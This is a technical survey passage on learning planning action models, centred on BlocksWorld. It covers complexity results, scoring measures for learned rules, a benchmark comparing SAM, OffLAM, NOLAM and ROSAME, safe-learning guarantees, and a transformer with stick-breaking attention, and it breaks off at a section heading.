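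A learner that doesn't share rules between blocks has far more to learn. For eight blocks it would need a separate entry for each pairing of 128 actions with 81 atoms, or about 26,800 bits by the same arithmetic. A learner that memorised which actions are legal in which states would need 695,417 × 128 entries, about 89 million. For three blocks the same table has only 22 × 18 = 396 entries, which even a very small network could store. A perfect score on three or four blocks is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the rules. Memorisation is harder with eight blocks, but the network may still have learned 128 separate actions, which would not help it with a ninth block.

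Specifying one of 695,417 states takes about 19 bits. With about 23 blocks, specifying one state takes as many bits as specifying the whole rule set.

The 83 bits also give a rough idea of how much data a learner needs. Observing whether an action was legal provides at most one bit, so no method can always identify one of the 6³² rule sets from fewer than 83 such observations. A learner that also sees the states gets more information per action. Many of the rule sets also behave identically, and a learner doesn't need to tell those apart.

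### Finding a plan and finding the shortest plan

Most of the complexity results concern a version of BlocksWorld without a gripper. Its only action moves a clear block directly to the table or onto another clear block, so one move corresponds to two gripper actions. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, proved that finding a shortest plan in this version is NP-hard. An algorithm that always found one in time polynomial in the number of blocks would also give polynomial-time algorithms for many problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

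Finding some plan is easy, because a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. With m blocks this takes at most 2m moves, or 32 gripper actions for eight blocks. But the plan can be far longer than necessary. If only the top block of a 100-block tower needs to move to the table, this method takes 197 moves instead of one.

Changing the recipe to leave alone every block already in its final position fixes this. A block is in its final position if it and everything beneath it are where the goal requires. If q blocks are in their final position, each of the other m − q has to move at least once, so the shortest plan has at least m − q moves. The changed recipe moves each of them at most twice, once to the table and once to its place, so its plan has at most 2(m − q) moves and is never more than twice as long as the shortest. Gupta and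 Nau's algorithm has the same guarantee and finds shorter plans in many cases, because it moves a block straight to its final position whenever it can.

The shortest plan is hard to find because of situations that Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Neither A nor C can go straight to its final position, because the other is in the way. One of them has to go to the table first, so the shortest plan has three moves instead of two. With one deadlock, it hardly matters which block goes to the table. But a large instance can contain many overlapping deadlocks, and a single move to the table may resolve several at once. Gupta and Nau showed that choosing the smallest set of such moves is as hard as a known NP-complete problem, removing as few arrows as possible from a network so that no loops remain.

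The Sussman anomaly, the three-block problem worked through earlier, is the textbook example of interacting goals. It is also one of the easy cases, because it contains no deadlock and Gupta and Nau's algorithm finds its shortest plan.

Finding shortest plans, the hard part, is manageable at moderate sizes. Slaney and Thiébaux wrote a program for it that, according to *Blocks World*, "copes pretty well with up to about 150 blocks". In the title of their 1995 report on the domain, they claim to handle ten thousand blocks in under a second.

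A network could pass a test that requires only valid plans without ever searching. It could move every block to the table and then build the goal stacks, which requires only keeping track of where the blocks are. A network that fails to find the shortest plans for large instances may still have learned the rules perfectly, since an exact solver with the correct rules also struggles once instances get large enough.

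Small additions to the domain can greatly change its difficulty. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) limits the table to a fixed number of positions, each with room for one stack, a kind of limit Gupta and Nau had already considered. With a limited table, finding a plan is still easy and finding a shortest one is still NP-hard. If the blocks also differ in size and none may rest on a smaller one, the length of the shortest plan can grow exponentially with the number of blocks. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the shortest solution with three positions and ten discs takes 1,023 moves.

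### Dead ends

A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, analysed 30 planning domains, including all those from the first four international competitions, and sorted them partly by their dead ends. BlocksWorld has none, with or without a gripper, because every action can be undone. The same is true of Logistics, Ferry and Gripper.

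In Sokoban a single push can make a problem unsolvable. Joseph Culberson proved in the 1990s that deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a power of the problem's size. Researchers believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Deciding whether a solution exists is easier in BlocksWorld. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, point out that no general policy can solve every Sokoban instance without search. In BlocksWorld they trained networks that solved, without search, instances far larger than those in training.

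Errors in a learned model do more harm in domains with dead ends. If an agent has slightly wrong BlocksWorld rules but sees the blocks after every action, it can make a new plan whenever an action fails or has an unexpected result, because the goal can still be reached from the current state. In Sokoban, a model that is wrong about one push may lead the agent into a state from which the goal can't be reached.

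### Planning without deletes

Hoffmann mainly studied a method that many successful planners use to estimate how far a state is from the goal. The planner ignores the delete effects of actions, so every atom that becomes true stays true, and it uses the length of a plan in this simplified world as its estimate. The shortest simplified plan is never longer than the shortest real one. Computing the length of the shortest simplified plan is NP-hard, so planners approximate it, but Hoffmann's proofs concern the exact value.

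Logistics shows why such a crude simplification can work. In a shortest real plan, a truck goes somewhere only to collect or deliver a package, and the simplified plan has to include the same trip. The simplified plan leaves out return journeys, because a truck that has left a place still counts as being there. Hoffmann proved that from any non-goal state in Logistics, a search needs at most one step that leaves the estimate unchanged before it can take a step that lowers it. Logistics, Ferry and Gripper are among the 12 of the 30 domains where a simple search method would find plans in polynomial time if it had the exact estimate. In 24 of the 30, the estimate never rates a dead end as solvable. One exception is Mystery, a transport domain with limited fuel. Without deletes, fuel is never used up, so the estimate can rate a state as solvable when the vehicles no longer have enough fuel.

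This method works much less well on BlocksWorld with a gripper. Suppose the gripper is holding C, B is on A, and the goal is to have B on the table and C on B. A real plan has five actions: put C down, unstack B, put B down, pick up C, stack C on B. Without deletes, three are enough, because the gripper can stack C on B immediately, then lift B, which still counts as clear, and put it down. The right first action, putting C down, raises the estimate from three to four, so a search that follows the estimate avoids it. Hoffmann showed that in larger instances the search may have to accept worse estimates for arbitrarily many steps. This never happens in the version without a gripper, although the puzzle is essentially the same.

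A learned model that has all the preconditions and add effects of BlocksWorld but none of the delete effects is the same as the simplified world. A planner using it would return the three-action plan, which fails because unstacking B is impossible once C is on top of it. In Logistics, the same omission would often do less harm, because the simplified plan would include most of the right trips and deliveries. The damage from missing effects therefore depends on the domain as well as on how many are missing.

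### What the rules leave out

In plain STRIPS, nothing changes unless an action changes it, each action has one definite result, and the state contains every relevant fact. Relaxing any of these assumptions adds something that a learner has to discover.

Under plain STRIPS, stack(x, y) either always adds a given atom or never does. If the effect can be conditional, as in the Lights Out puzzle, the learner must also find the condition. Two blocks give 11 candidate atoms. The condition for an effect on one of them can require each of the other ten to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible conditions. Quantified effects change every object that meets some description, including objects that the action does not name. Adding one such block raises the number of atoms to 19 and the number of possible conditions to 3¹⁸, about 387 million.

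Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026) deal with this explosion in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* by starting from the simplest hypotheses. Their system, OHCAM, first assumes that an action always adds an atom, always deletes it, or never affects it. It then adds conditions one at a time, and only when the data favour a more complicated rule. It also chooses its own experiments, preferring actions for which its current hypotheses predict different results. After 100 actions per domain, planners using its rules solved at least 96% of new tasks in five of six domains and 70% in the sixth. A method limited to plain STRIPS solved none in five of the domains.

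Jewett and colleagues also built a physical BlocksWorld with magnetic blocks that stick together when stacked, so that moving one block can move another. A robot arm using rules that OHCAM learned from 250 actions solved all ten test tasks, while rules without conditional effects solved 20%. But OHCAM receives the predicates in advance and assumes that a chain of relations connects each affected object to the objects named in the action.

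In a deterministic domain, one counterexample is enough to reject a rule, and SIFT relies on this. If the gripper drops a block one time in ten, a single failed lift no longer refutes a rule, and the learner has to estimate a probability. Estimating that 10% rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 attempted lifts. The learner may also need to know which chance events occur together.

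STRIPS atoms are true or false, so the rules cannot directly express quantities, such as a journey using fuel in proportion to its length. A domain's author can create a separate object for each unit of fuel, as in Mystery, but this becomes clumsy for large or continuous amounts. A learner that handles numbers has to find a formula instead of choosing from a finite list of entries, so a count like the 83 bits no longer applies.

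*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) covers both chance and quantities. A language model writes code for the predictable part of a world, such as the cost of an order, and the system corrects the code against recorded events. For the unpredictable part, the system builds a graph of which variables influence which others, starting from the language model's suggestions. In a 50-day coffee shop simulation, a planner using the full system finished with an average budget of 9,951. Replacing the graph with separate predictions for each variable lowered the average to 4,853 and made the results vary much more between runs. The learned graph correctly linked customer satisfaction to the number of customers that day, but also falsely linked the stocks of coffee and milk. The language model began with a written description of the shop and general knowledge of how shops work,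 so the result does not show how well the method would do in a world with unfamiliar rules.

Hidden state means that the learner sees only some of the atoms. This doesn't matter when the visible atoms determine the rest. In a BlocksWorld variant that Jansen and colleagues studied, the recorded states can omit clear and ontable, because a block is clear if nothing is on it and on the table if it is not on another block. Learning is harder when the visible atoms change from step to step. In *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014), Amir and Chang's algorithm observed only 10 of 209 BlocksWorld atoms after each of 1,000 random actions. It produced a logical formula describing all the rule sets that fit the observations, and the rules printed in the paper were one of the possible solutions.

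A harder kind of hidden state involves facts that a learner never observes and must infer from their consequences. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, test for this with AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which involve chance. A person or an AI model first explores a world without a goal, then must fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice when a rule changes, or reach a target arrangement. Scores depend only on behaviour, so the learner can represent the world in any form.

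People outperformed all five AI models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The comparison favoured people somewhat, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. Much stronger models have also appeared since. More interestingly, people used about an eighth of their actions to reset the world and another eighth to wait and watch, whereas every model used less than 7% for both combined. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which is a sensible way to check whether a result depends on chance or on something out of sight.

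Other agents break the STRIPS assumption. If a second gripper works at the same table, blocks move without any action by the first, and the same action in the same visible state can have different results. The learner then needs a model of the second gripper's goals, which may change in response to the learner's own actions. AutumnBench includes the strategy game Nim, but Warrier and colleagues leave worlds with several agents to future work.

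## Scoring learned rules against the true ones

AutumnBench scores learners in its grid worlds only by their behaviour. When a learner produces STRIPS rules and the true ones are known, researchers can also compare the two sets entry by entry, or give the learned rules to a planner and see whether its plans work. *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, 2025) compares how researchers evaluated nine earlier learning algorithms and finds no agreed measures or standard benchmark. It groups the measures into three families and applies all of them to four algorithms.

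### Three families of scores

The simplest family compares the rules as text. For an action a, let pre*(a) be the true preconditions and pre(a) the learned ones. Syntactic precision is the share of the learned preconditions that are correct, and syntactic recall is the share of the true preconditions that the learner found:

P(a) = |pre(a) ∩ pre*(a)| / |pre(a)|

R(a) = |pre(a) ∩ pre*(a)| / |pre*(a)|

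The same formulas work for effects, and the average over all actions gives a score for the domain. Stern and colleagues give the example of an action that unloads a package from a truck. Its true preconditions are that the truck is at the location and the package is in the truck. Suppose the learned version instead requires both the truck and the package to be at the location. Precision and recall are both 1/2, but the learned preconditions rule out every state in which the package can be unloaded, because a package inside a truck does not count as being at any location.

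The second family measures predictive power. It needs a collection of test states and an environment in which to try actions, but no reference model. Let app(a) be the test states in which a is applicable under the learned rules, and app*(a) those in which it really is:

P_app(a) = |app(a) ∩ app*(a)| / |app(a)|

R_app(a) = |app(a) ∩ app*(a)| / |app*(a)|

Low precision means that the learned rules permit impossible actions, and low recall means that they rule out possible ones. Precision and recall are also computed for effects, using only the cases in which the action is applicable both in reality and under the learned rules. Here precision is the share of predicted changes that really happen, and recall is the share of real changes that the rules predict. For example, if the learned rule for stack(x, y) omits the deletion of clear(y), it predicts four of the five atom changes that really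 happen and no others, so precision is 1 and recall is 4/5.

For the third family, a planner receives the learned rules and a set of test problems, with a limit on time and memory. The solving ratio is the share of problems for which it finds a plan that works in the real environment, and the false-plan ratio is the share for which it finds a plan that fails there. The two can add up to less than 1 because the planner may find no plan.

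Precision figures from different papers are not always comparable, because some depend on conventions. If the learned rules never permit an action, its applicability precision is 0/0. Stern and colleagues set it to 1 and the recall to 0. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) compares the sets of successor states that the learned and true rules generate, and sets precision to 0 when the learned rules generate none. It also divides its 500 test states per instance equally among the actions, so that a common action cannot hide errors in a rare one.

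### One missing precondition

Suppose a learner has all the BlocksWorld rules right, except that its version of stack(x, y) lacks the precondition clear(y). Block C sits on B, block A is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. Under the true rules, the shortest plan has four steps: unstack(C, B), put-down(C), pick-up(A), stack(A, B). Under the learned rules, the shortest plan is pick-up(A), stack(A, B). In the real domain, stack(A, B) fails in that plan because C is still on B.

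Most of this learner's scores are high. The applicability scores here are based on all 22 three-block states, with each counted once, and exclude attempts to stack a block on itself.

| Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions, syntactic | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Effects, syntactic | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Predicted applicability | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Predicted effects | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The learner has found eight of the nine preconditions. Its recall is 1/2 for stack and 1 for the other three actions, which averages 0.875. The true rules permit 12 combinations of a state and a stack action, and the learned rules permit 18, so applicability precision is 2/3 for stack and 0.92 on average across the four actions. The score for predicted effects is perfect because it excludes actions that the true rules forbid.

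The choice of test states can hide this small error. The four-step plan passes through five states, including the start and the goal, and the learned rules are right about every action in all five. In the two states where the gripper holds a block, both other blocks are clear, so the missing precondition makes no difference. An evaluator who took the test states from correct solutions to this problem would give the learner a perfect score.

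The two-step plan leaves this path at its first action. Picking up A while C is still on B is legal, but in the resulting state the learned rules wrongly permit stack(A, B). The planner takes this route because the error offers a shortcut to the goal. It compares many possible sequences and returns a short one, so a mistake that makes the goal seem closer is likely to appear in the plan even if it affects few states. Stern and colleagues make the same point in statistical terms. The states a planner visits depend on the rules it uses, so test states collected with the true rules may not represent the states it visits with the learned ones.

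How often the error matters depends on the problem. With three blocks, an empty gripper and the goal on(A, B), there are ten starting states where the goal is not yet true. In two of them, every shortest plan under the learned rules is false. In four others, a false plan ties with a correct one, and in the last four every shortest plan is correct. A planner that returns shortest plans would have a false-plan ratio between 20% and 60%, depending on how it breaks ties, although the rules are wrong in only one of 27 entries.

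An extra precondition in a learned rule can only remove options, so the planner may find a longer plan or none, but any plan it finds is still correct. Missing preconditions, missing delete effects and false add effects can all create shortcuts that the true rules don't allow.

### Four learners

Stern and colleagues tested SAM, OffLAM, NOLAM and ROSAME. All four receive traces that include the states, along with the names and arguments of the predicates and actions. This makes their task easier than that of SIFT, which receives only actions. According to Jewett and colleagues, most methods of this kind search for rules by eliminating candidate preconditions and effects that don't fit the observations.

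SAM (Safe Action Model learning) does this particularly cautiously. In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) start by assuming that everything is a precondition and nothing is an effect. For stack(x, y), the 11 candidate atoms and their negations make 22 initial preconditions. Each time the action occurs in a trace, SAM removes the preconditions that were false just before it and adds whatever became true or false as effects. The first stack action in the data removes half the preconditions, because either the atom or its negation must have been false in each pair. If y was on the table that time and on another block the next, SAM also removes the precondition ontable(y).

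Ten preconditions then remain, and no further data from legal states can remove any of them. Two are the true ones, holding(x) and clear(y). The other eight are negative conditions such as "x is not on the table" and "y is not on x", which are always true when the gripper is holding x. SAM's rules for BlocksWorld also look different from the standard ones but behave identically.

OffLAM learns from traces in which some atoms are missing from the recorded states. It uses logical rules to fill in some of the missing atoms, and learns preconditions and effects from the incomplete states before and after each action (Lamanna, Saetti and Gerevini, 2025, *Lifted action models learning from partial traces*). NOLAM learns from traces that contain errors. It calculates how probable different sets of action rules are given the data, then either chooses the most probable set or draws one at random according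 to the probabilities (Lamanna and Serafini, 2024, *Action Model Learning from Noisy Traces*). ROSAME, by Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, uses deep learning and also tolerates errors, but its designers built it mainly to learn from images, which a later section covers.

### The test on 20 domains

The benchmark has 20 domains from the learning tracks of the International Planning Competition, including BlocksWorld, Ferry, Gripper, Sokoban and the sliding-tile puzzle. For each domain, Stern and colleagues generated ten training traces of 5 to 45 states. An agent followed a planner's solution but took a random action with probability 0.2, after which the planner replanned. They used an optimal planner for about 30% of the problems and a faster, non-optimal one for the rest, because the two kinds of plan contain different actions. In a domain about mixing drinks, for example, an optimal plan refills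 a used glass in one action, while another plan may clean it first.

The test states came from 100 further traces of the same kind. The problem-solving scores used ten new problems per domain, minus any that the planner Fast Downward could not solve with the true rules within 60 seconds. ROSAME's results vary from run to run, so its scores are averages over five runs.

Four of the 20 domains show the range of outcomes. Childsnack is about making and serving sandwiches, TPP about buying goods at several markets, and Goldminer about digging through rock to reach gold.

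| Domain | Algorithm | Syntactic precision | Applicability precision | Applicability recall | Problems solved | False plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | SAM | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | OffLAM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | NOLAM | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | ROSAME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Childsnack | SAM | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
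| | OffLAM | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | NOLAM | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | ROSAME | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TPP | SAM | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | OffLAM | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | NOLAM | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | ROSAME | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Goldminer | SAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | OffLAM | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
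| | NOLAM | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | ROSAME | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

All four algorithms score perfectly on every measure of behaviour in BlocksWorld, including predicted effects. SAM and NOLAM have low syntactic precision only because their rules include harmless negative conditions. Counting SAM's surplus preconditions as above gives an average precondition precision of 0.325 over the four actions. Averaging this with its effect precision of 1 gives 0.66, the score in the table.

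In Childsnack the syntactic scores are misleading. OffLAM and ROSAME have a precision of 0.97 and solve no problems, while SAM has the lowest precision of the four and solves them all. The domain's rules refer to one particular object, the kitchen, and only SAM's implementation can handle a fixed object inside a rule, so the other three miss a precondition that involves it. As in the three-block example, the missing precondition has a small effect on the test states (OffLAM's applicability precision is still 0.92) but affects every plan.

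The results on TPP are the opposite. Its actions take three to seven arguments, compared with one or two in BlocksWorld, so each has many more candidate preconditions, and ten traces are too few for SAM and NOLAM to rule out the false ones. Their learned rules permit fewer than 30% of the actions that are really possible, and the planner finds no plan with them. OffLAM assumes that preconditions are never negative, which removes most of the extra candidates, and the planner solves all the problems with its rules. This assumption suits the benchmark because none of the 20 domains needs negative preconditions.

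Goldminer shows the drawback of OffLAM's approach and is the clearest case of planning revealing an error that the predictive scores did not reflect. OffLAM's applicability and effect scores there are all 1.00, yet every plan made with its rules fails. OffLAM left out one action's delete effect because it never appeared in the training traces. The omission didn't lower the scores, presumably because the atom that the action deletes was also already false whenever the action occurred in the test traces. SAM and NOLAM had not seen the effect either, but they kept "this atom is false" as a precondition, which stopped the planner from using the action where the missing effect would matter.

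Even among algorithms that produce no false plans, predictive scores are only a rough guide to usefulness. SAM's applicability recall is 0.87 on an elevator domain, where it solves one problem in ten, and 0.77 on a satellite domain, where it solves all ten. Usefulness depends on whether the plans need the actions that the learned rules wrongly forbid.

BlocksWorld therefore does not distinguish these methods. All four have perfect behaviour scores on seven of the 20 domains, including Ferry, Sokoban and the sliding-tile puzzle. On Gripper, ROSAME solves only 60% of the problems and returns false plans for the rest, while the other three solve them all. A new method that scores 1.00 on BlocksWorld has matched these four, but at least two of them fail completely on each of Childsnack, TPP and Goldminer.

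The comparison is a limited basis for ranking the algorithms. The traces were complete and free of errors, which suits SAM but does not test what OffLAM, NOLAM and ROSAME were built to handle. Stern and colleagues also did not tune ROSAME's settings, which can greatly affect deep learning results.

### Rules that never produce false plans

SAM's record of no false plans on any of the 20 domains follows from a theorem. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, began from what successful actions can show about the rules. If s is the state before an action a and s′ the state after it, with negative facts included in both, then over all occurrences of a in the data

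∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′.

A precondition must have been true every time the action occurred. But an atom that was true every time isn't necessarily a precondition, so the lower bound on the set of preconditions is the empty set. Rules with correct effects and no preconditions would fit any collection of successful traces. The learner in the three-block example could have seen thousands of legal stack actions without any contradicting its rule.

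Stern and Juba take the largest possible set of preconditions and the smallest possible set of effects. The resulting rules are safe, meaning that any action they allow is possible and has exactly the predicted result. The action is possible because the learned preconditions always include the true ones. The predicted result is correct even when a true effect is missing from the learned rules, because an effect can be missing only if the fact was already true before every observed use of the action. That fact is then also a learned precondition, so it is true before and after any use the rules allow. This is how SAM avoided false plans in Goldminer.

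The price is that some solvable problems have no solution under the learned rules. No finite number of traces guarantees the exact rules, since an action may never occur in them, or may occur only in similar states. But Stern and Juba could bound how often this matters, and Juba and colleagues extended the result to lifted rules. If N is the number of candidate atoms summed over all actions, then

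m ≥ (1/ε) · (2 ln 3 · N + ln(1/δ))

traces are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that at most a share ε of problems is unsolvable with the learned rules. For BlocksWorld N is 32, the number counted in the previous section, so 5% for both ε and δ requires about 1,470 traces. The number of blocks does not appear in the formula. The 2017 version, which treats every grounded action separately, would require about 331,000 traces for eight blocks, and the rules would be no use for nine.

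The guarantee covers only problems from the same source as the training traces. If the training problems all had low stacks, safe rules might forbid something that tall stacks require, and the theorem gives no limit on how often this happens. The proof also assumes that no action takes the same object as two of its arguments. That assumption fails in four of the 20 benchmark domains, including Childsnack, TPP and Goldminer, although SAM produced no false plans there either.

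In practice SAM needs far less data than the formula suggests. Juba and colleagues gave it traces one action at a time until its rules were equivalent to the true ones. One trace was enough in 11 of the 12 domains, and the twelfth needed two. In BlocksWorld, SAM needed 13 actions with seven blocks and 42 with 14 blocks, probably because more steps pass in a longer plan before every kind of action has appeared. FAMA, an earlier algorithm that turns the learning task itself into a planning problem, needed 22 and 72 actions. The stopping point was found by comparing the learned rules with the true ones, so a user without the true rules could not have known when to stop.

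### Failed actions and well-chosen questions

Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, address the stopping problem by tracking every set of rules that fits the data. Their algorithm, VSLAM, stores only the boundaries of this collection. SAM's rules form the cautious boundary, and the optimistic boundary consists of rules that permit everything the data have not ruled out. Plans made with the cautious rules always work, and if even the optimistic rules give no plan, the problem has no solution. When the two boundaries meet, the learner has found the true rules and can detect this.

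The optimistic boundary moves only when an action fails. Suppose the gripper is holding A, tries to stack it on B, and fails because C is already on B. Of the ten preconditions that SAM would keep for stack, only clear(B) is false in this state, so clear(y) must be a real precondition. This one failure corrects the faulty rule in the three-block example. The boundaries would still never meet in BlocksWorld, because no legal state can show whether a condition like "y is not on x" is part of the rule.

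Aineto and Scala found the standard versions of their four test domains, one of them BlocksWorld, too easy for a useful experiment, because after the planner had solved two problems, further problems added no new kinds of successful action. They gave the actions extra arguments, which multiplied the number of distinct examples by 10 to 30. In this harder BlocksWorld, the cautious rules generally described the domain better than the optimistic ones. In two of the other domains, the optimistic rules did well, especially when the learner had seen few successful actions.

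A learner can seek out informative failures instead of waiting for them. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Asking the Right Questions*, assume an agent whose rules are hidden but which can report how many steps of a given plan it can carry out from a given state, and what state it ends up in. Their algorithm builds up the rules one entry at a time. For each possible entry, such as clear(y) in the preconditions of stack, it considers three versions, in which the atom must be true, must be false, or doesn't matter. It then looks for a question to which two of the versions would give different answers, and discards the version whose answer disagrees with the agent's.

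Finding such a question is a planning problem. The planner works with both versions of the rules at once and searches for a state in which they disagree about whether an action is possible or what its result is. For the missing precondition, one suitable question reuses the false plan from the three-block example. It starts with C on B and asks about the plan pick-up(A), stack(A, B). An agent with the true rules can carry out only the first step, which exposes the error.

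The algorithm needed 48 questions for BlocksWorld, 17 for Gripper, 68 for Logistics and 535 for the card game FreeCell. Verma and colleagues prove that it always ends with rules that are functionally equivalent to the agent's. They also ran FAMA on random traces of three actions. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct rules sooner than the algorithm did, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as more data arrived, so it was hard to know when to stop. Asking the questions requires placing the agent in chosen states and letting actions fail, which is easy in a simulator but not with a robot and breakable blocks.

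Other learners collect their own data by acting. *Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning* (Lamanna, Serafini and Traverso, 2021) describes OLAM, an algorithm that chooses goals that should lead to informative states and updates its rules as it carries out the plans. OLAM is now part of AMLGym, the software package that grew out of the 20-domain benchmark. The AMLGym documentation also lists two other active learners, one that acts at random and one that chooses actions for the information they should provide, and the four algorithms from the original comparison.

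## Transformers trained on action sequences

Unlike the learners in the previous section, which produce rules that a person can read, a transformer trained on BlocksWorld sequences produces only weights. Researchers therefore have to test both whether its predictions are right and whether they can extract rules from it that a planner can use. At the KR 2026 conference on knowledge representation, Núñez-Molina and colleagues presented a study of both questions in five domains.

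### Judging actions without seeing the state

The network receives a trace of grounded actions and, for each one, outputs an estimate of the probability that the action is impossible at that point. It never receives the states between actions. In eight-block BlocksWorld, each of the 128 grounded actions is a single symbol, and nothing in the input shows that stack(A, B) and stack(A, C) both involve block A.

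Whether an action is possible depends on the starting state, which a list of actions leaves out. Under the study's definition of a valid trace, a precondition counts as true if no earlier action has affected it. The false plan for the Sussman anomaly (pick-up(B), stack(B, C), pick-up(A), stack(A, B)) is therefore valid, because no action before pick-up(A) affects clear(A). The plan fails only because C sits on A at the start.

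The researchers encoded the starting state as setup actions at the front of each trace. The action init-false makes every atom false, and then one action for each atom true at the start, such as init-on(C, A), makes that atom true. For the Sussman anomaly, this prefix has seven actions. The last action to affect clear(A) before pick-up(A) is now init-false, so pick-up(A) is correctly treated as impossible. The researchers also tried a shorter encoding in which a single action stands for a whole starting state from a fixed list of 50 or 100.

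As with the automata discussed earlier, classifying every trace correctly amounts to knowing every possible next action.

### One attention head per atom

Checking a precondition means finding the latest action that affected one atom. The first of the study's two networks, the STRIPS Transformer, has this operation built in. It consists of a single layer of attention heads, and each head keeps track of one atom p. In any transformer, a head computes a query, a key and a value for each position in the sequence, and a position draws on the values of earlier positions whose keys match its query. In the STRIPS Transformer all three are single numbers with a fixed meaning. For an action a,

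- the query is 1 if p is a precondition of a, and 0 otherwise
- the key is 1 if a adds or deletes p, and 0 otherwise
- the value is 1 if a deletes p, and 0 otherwise.

During training, these numbers can take any value between 0 and 1. For eight blocks, the researchers used 100 heads, so there are 100 × 128 × 3 = 38,400 such numbers for the 128 actions.

For the action at position i and an earlier action at position j, the head computes the score S(i, j) = Q(i) · K(j). The score is 1 only if the later action needs p and the earlier one affects it. Several earlier actions may score 1, but only the latest matters, so the head turns the scores into weights as follows:

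w(i, j) = S(i, j) · ∏ (1 − S(i, k)), where k runs over the positions between j and i.

This is stick-breaking attention, which divides a total attention weight of 1 among positions as if breaking pieces off a stick. It works backwards from the most recent action, giving each position a fraction of the remaining weight equal to its score. A position with score 1 takes all the remaining weight, so older positions get none.

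The head's output for action i is the weighted sum y_p(i) = Σ w(i, j) · V(j). It is 1 if the latest relevant action deleted p. It is 0 if that action added p, if no earlier action affected p, or if p is not a precondition of action i. The network then combines all heads:

y(i) = 1 − ∏ (1 − y_p(i)), where p runs over all atoms.

This is a smooth version of "at least one precondition is false". Applying the same formula to all positions estimates whether the whole trace is invalid.

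Núñez-Molina and colleagues prove that, with the right parameter values, this network agrees with the true rules on every trace. Their preliminary results also include a proof that if the network still agrees on every trace after each value is rounded to 0 or 1, the rules those values encode are equivalent to the true ones. Nobody can check every trace, so in practice the evidence comes from samples of traces.

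### A three-action sequence by hand

In the sequence pick-up(A), stack(A, B), pick-up(B), given without a prefix, the third action is illegal because A is on top of B. Two attention heads are enough to show how the network detects the illegal action.

| Head | | pick-up(A) | stack(A, B) | pick-up(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear(B) | query | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | key | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | value | 0 | 1 | 1 |
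| | **output** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| handempty | query | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | **output** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the clear(B) head, pick-up(B) has query 1 and stack(A, B) has key 1, so their score is 1 and stack(A, B) receives all the attention weight. The value of stack(A, B) is 1 because it deletes clear(B), so the head outputs 1 for pick-up(B).

In the handempty head, both earlier actions have score 1, because pick-up(A) deletes handempty and stack(A, B) adds it back. The more recent action, stack(A, B), gets weight 1, and pick-up(A) gets weight 0. The value of stack(A, B) is 0, so the head outputs 0, which means this precondition holds. The head for ontable(B) also outputs 0, because no earlier action affects that atom. Combining the heads gives 1 for pick-up(B) and 0 for the other two actions.

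Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which gives equal scores equal weights. In the handempty head, softmax would give each earlier action a weight of 1/2 and produce an output of 0.5, which doesn't show whether the gripper is empty. Stick-breaking also works reasonably well with scores that aren't exactly 0 or 1. If both scores were 0.9, the weights would be 0.9 for stack(A, B) and 0.09 for pick-up(A), with 0.01 of the stick left over. The output would be 0.09, close to the right answer. Because the formula is smooth, gradient descent can adjust the numbers gradually during training.

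Illegal actions cause a problem when the trace continues after them. Suppose unstack(A, B) follows the failed pick-up(B). It is legal, because the failed action changed nothing. But pick-up(B) would be the latest action with key 1 in the handempty head, and its value is 1, so the network would wrongly classify unstack(A, B) as impossible. During training, the researchers therefore prevent later actions from attending to any action labelled impossible.

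### The Stick-Breaking Transformer

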